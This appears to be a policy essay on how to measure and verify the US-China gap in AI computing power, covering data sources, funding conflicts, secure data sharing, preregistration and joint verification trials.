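Epoch AI is the obvious group to count compute, but figures from an American non-profit may not persuade Beijing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry, publishes its own reports on the country's computing power. A body in a neutral country could publish both sets of figures side by side and explain the differences. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute has done something similar for military spending since the 1960s. Scholars in many countries use its estimates for China, which are regularly well above Beijing's official figures.

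Research using simulation games may be limited more by how the games are designed than by how many can be run. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports that the centre has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, companies and foreign partners. They are mainly meant to prepare the players for a crisis. If a few hundred had used the same scenario and randomly varied the compute gap between states, RAND might already know whether a growing gap makes players more aggressive.

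In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is responsible for testing AI capabilities. IFP wants Congress to give it at least $84 million a year and 184 staff. Congress allowed CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million in 2024. IFP also wants CAISI to place staff inside AI companies and organise outside evaluators. The proposals are meant to help the government manage the automation of AI research, but the staff inside companies could also see how much compute each research team uses, which economists need to know to estimate the research elasticity.

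Based on IFP's figures, CAISI's total spending would be about $460,000 a year per employee. At that rate, a team of ten maintaining a dataset of compute by state and year would cost under $5 million a year. The actual cost would probably be lower, because the team would not have to run large models.

Only intelligence agencies are likely to find compute that a government has hidden. IFP proposes that the NSA, CIA and FBI combine their work on Chinese technology in one organisation and hire commercial AI specialists. Agencies could then release a range for China's total compute without revealing their sources. The CIA did this with Soviet military spending, reporting its estimates publicly to Congress from the 1970s. In 1976 it roughly doubled its estimate of the share of the Soviet economy that went to defence, so researchers should not treat an official estimate as the truth.

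Some Chinese institutions could take part in the rest. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has held talks with Brookings on AI and national security since 2019. In 2025 a group of Chinese universities and laboratories formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to other countries' AI institutes. Either could help find Chinese players for a wargame, though a game about attacking American data centres would probably need official approval.

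The United Nations could give findings a wider audience. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 AI experts but limited it to non-military matters. The panel might be able to review methods for counting chips, but not research on whether a gap in computing power leads to war. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research could take on that research, although it relies on voluntary contributions, many of them from governments with an interest in the results.

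### Where the money comes from

One philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), supports several of these institutions. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* credits it with making that project possible. Granted AI's *Epoch AI General Support 2025* lists it as a sponsor of Epoch AI, which relies mainly on donations. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* records that it gave RAND $10 million over three years to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

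None of this shows that the funder has influenced a result. The funder is more likely to influence which questions researchers ask, since people who want a grant tend to study what the funder worries about. All three institutions would also lose money if its priorities changed.

RAND replies that donors and grantors have no influence over its findings or recommendations. Its AGI centre starts its own projects and pays for them from gifts and RAND's operating income. *How We're Funded* adds that RAND as a whole has more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors, that it publishes their names and its accounts, and that its research is free of commercial, partisan and ideological bias.

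RAND has so many funders that no single philanthropist is likely to control it. But the total does not show how much one centre depends on one donor, so RAND could answer the concern better by publishing the amounts for each centre. Its rule covers findings but not the choice of topics. Chinese readers may worry instead about US federal agencies, which are among the main sponsors of RAND's research.

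Some think tanks also take money from companies whose interests they write about. Brookings' *Honor Roll* (2026) lists Amazon among donors of $500,000 to $999,999 in the year to June 2025. Brookings later doubted that defences could reliably protect data centres like Amazon's in the Middle East, a view unfavourable to companies building them. The influence of anonymous gifts is harder to judge, and the same list includes at least one anonymous donor of $2 million or more.

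### Researchers who also campaign

Anthropic argues for tighter export controls on its Chinese competitors. In support, its *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, which are ratios of 25 to 1 and 50 to 1. The estimate may be correct, but it compares two companies' production and leaves out the chips that China imports, smuggles or rents. Pilz and Khan, who count computing power by the user's home country, put the American lead at about 8 to 1.

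Anthropic says it wants democracies to lead because authoritarian governments could use advanced AI for repression. It also claims that a large American lead would help talks with Chinese experts on AI safety. This is a prediction about the effect of the compute gap, and researchers with no stake in the answer could test it, for example by asking Chinese specialists whether they would join such talks and varying the size of the American lead in the question.

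In the same report, IFP calls for tighter chip controls and recommends that the United States and China jointly develop guidelines on rapid AI progress. It argues that a longer US lead would give Washington more time and leverage to manage the risks. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether the guidelines were meant to help both countries or to slow China down.

Other authors have different stakes. OpenAI benefits if governments see compute as a source of national power, because they will then have more reason to support its data centres. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, so it gains if officials think export controls do not work. Evidence that an AI race is likely to end in war would strengthen MIRI's case for a halt.

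The field is also so small that the same few people appear in several places. Michael Horowitz co-edited the collection by Kreps and colleagues and directs the University of Pennsylvania centre that commissioned it with RAND. He and RAND's president are on OpenAI's list of interviewees. Miles Brundage worked on the compute paper by Sastry and colleagues while at OpenAI, then wrote for the collection. When two of these publications agree, that may be one view repeated rather than independent confirmation.

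### Secrets, and findings that could help an attacker

Companies hold much of the best evidence and have commercial reasons to keep it private, as METR's redacted report on Anthropic showed. IFP thinks they could release more without much harm, and wants them to publish how they divide compute between training, other research and serving customers, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. It argues that leading American and Chinese companies probably already know most of the general technical facts, so publication would not change who is ahead. It would exempt new breakthroughs and leave this disclosure voluntary, so a company could still withhold the most revealing numbers.

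MIRI's team identifies some questions that only developers or governments are well placed to answer. Developers know how well they protect their models. Governments might be able to find out whether monitoring the local power grid could reveal a training run. If the method worked, publishing it would also teach states how to hide a training run, for instance by using batteries to smooth out power demand.

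Studies of how quickly a country could rebuild its compute raise the same problem, because the full results would amount to a list of the best targets. Researchers could publish what share of national compute the ten largest sites hold without identifying which electrical transformer would take longest to replace. Even publishing only the overall rebuilding time could affect an enemy's decision, since the enemy might be deterred if rebuilding would take three months but encouraged to attack if it would take three years.

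Governments might therefore want to see the results before deciding whether to release them. But if they published only the reassuring ones, rivals would learn to treat silence as a sign of weakness. Before the study begins, the researchers and the government should agree on what they will publish, whatever they find.

### Sharing data without giving it away

American airlines have faced a similar problem with safety records, which could embarrass them or help competitors. Since 2007 they have pooled flight data in a system that MITRE, a non-profit, runs for the aviation regulator. Analysts can look for dangers across the industry without exposing individual airlines. The US Census Bureau lets approved researchers study confidential company records in secure rooms and checks their results before letting them take any out.

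Cloud companies could deposit records of how many chips customers from each country rent. Researchers would work with the full records but take out only national totals. But if only two companies rented chips to Malaysian customers, each could find the other's figure by subtracting its own from the total. The organisers would have to combine countries' totals until no company could do this.

### Fixing the method in advance

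An analyst who can choose between counting rules can usually find one that gives the desired result. A study of compute and crises could count chips by location, owner or user, measure them by speed or memory bandwidth, and define a crisis in two ways, which makes 12 possible analyses. If compute had no effect and the analyses were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5 percent significance level would be 46 percent. The actual chance would be lower because the analyses overlap, but still well above 5 percent.

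Preregistration, which means filing the hypothesis and method before seeing the data, removes much of this freedom. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease that one American health agency had funded. Researchers began registering such trials in 2000. Of the 30 trials before then, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 afterwards. Treatments and standards of care had also changed, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

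In adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and write down what result would change their minds. Supporters of MAIM could do this with Mazarr. They might agree on a wargame in which half the players have exposed data centres and half have hardened ones, and each side would predict which group races harder.

The method may not bring people much closer to agreement. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. After weeks of work, the typical estimate was 20 percent in the worried group and 0.12 percent among the sceptics. The participants did find some questions, due to be settled by 2030, whose answers would shift their estimates.

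A rival team can lack the internal disagreement that a collaboration between opponents has. In 1976 the CIA gave Team B, a group of outside hawks, access to its evidence on Soviet forces. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had about 235. The team's members all started from a similar view, so they had little reason to challenge one another.

### Joint research between rivals

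In 1986, during a pause in Soviet nuclear testing, an American environmental group agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near the main Soviet test site. American scientists began installing them within about two months. Two years later, the governments carried out the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each country's scientists measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. A treaty limiting underground tests, signed in 1974, came into force in 1990. Relations were already improving, but the experiment helped settle a long dispute over how to measure the explosions. Sastry and colleagues cite the experiment as a model for pilot studies of compute.

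In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at an American national laboratory, describe how inspectors verified the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz point out that experts could check such measurements against objective standards, and that nobody has an equivalent test for what an AI system might do. They think it may be too early for AI arms control, but not for measures that build confidence through openness.

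Chip counts could be a good place to start because they are also physical measurements. American and Chinese teams could both use satellite images and power records to estimate the number of chips in the same two commercial data centres, one in each country. The owners would then tell both teams the true numbers. If both teams' estimates were within 20 percent of those numbers, their governments would have some reason to trust the method elsewhere. IFP wants CAISI and industry to build hardware test sites and a data centre designed for verification, which could host later trials without exposing a working laboratory.

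Paired teams in Washington and Beijing could also run the same crisis game, with the same script and definition of escalation, and exchange anonymized transcripts. Each team would check the other's translation, since a small change in how a briefing describes the gap in computing power could change what players do.

Political disputes can quickly end this kind of joint work. From 1995 to 1998, American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories cooperated on protecting and accounting for nuclear material. The programme collapsed after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapon designs. American officials now have even more reason to worry that a joint AI project could be used for espionage.

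An institute with several members may be more durable. In 1972 scientific organisations from 12 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, where scientists from both blocs worked on shared problems such as energy. When the Reagan administration withdrew American support in 1982, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences took over the membership with private money, and the institute survived. A similar institute for compute could have universities as members. It could begin by counting chips in third countries such as Malaysia, so that neither Washington nor Beijing would have to open its own data centres first.
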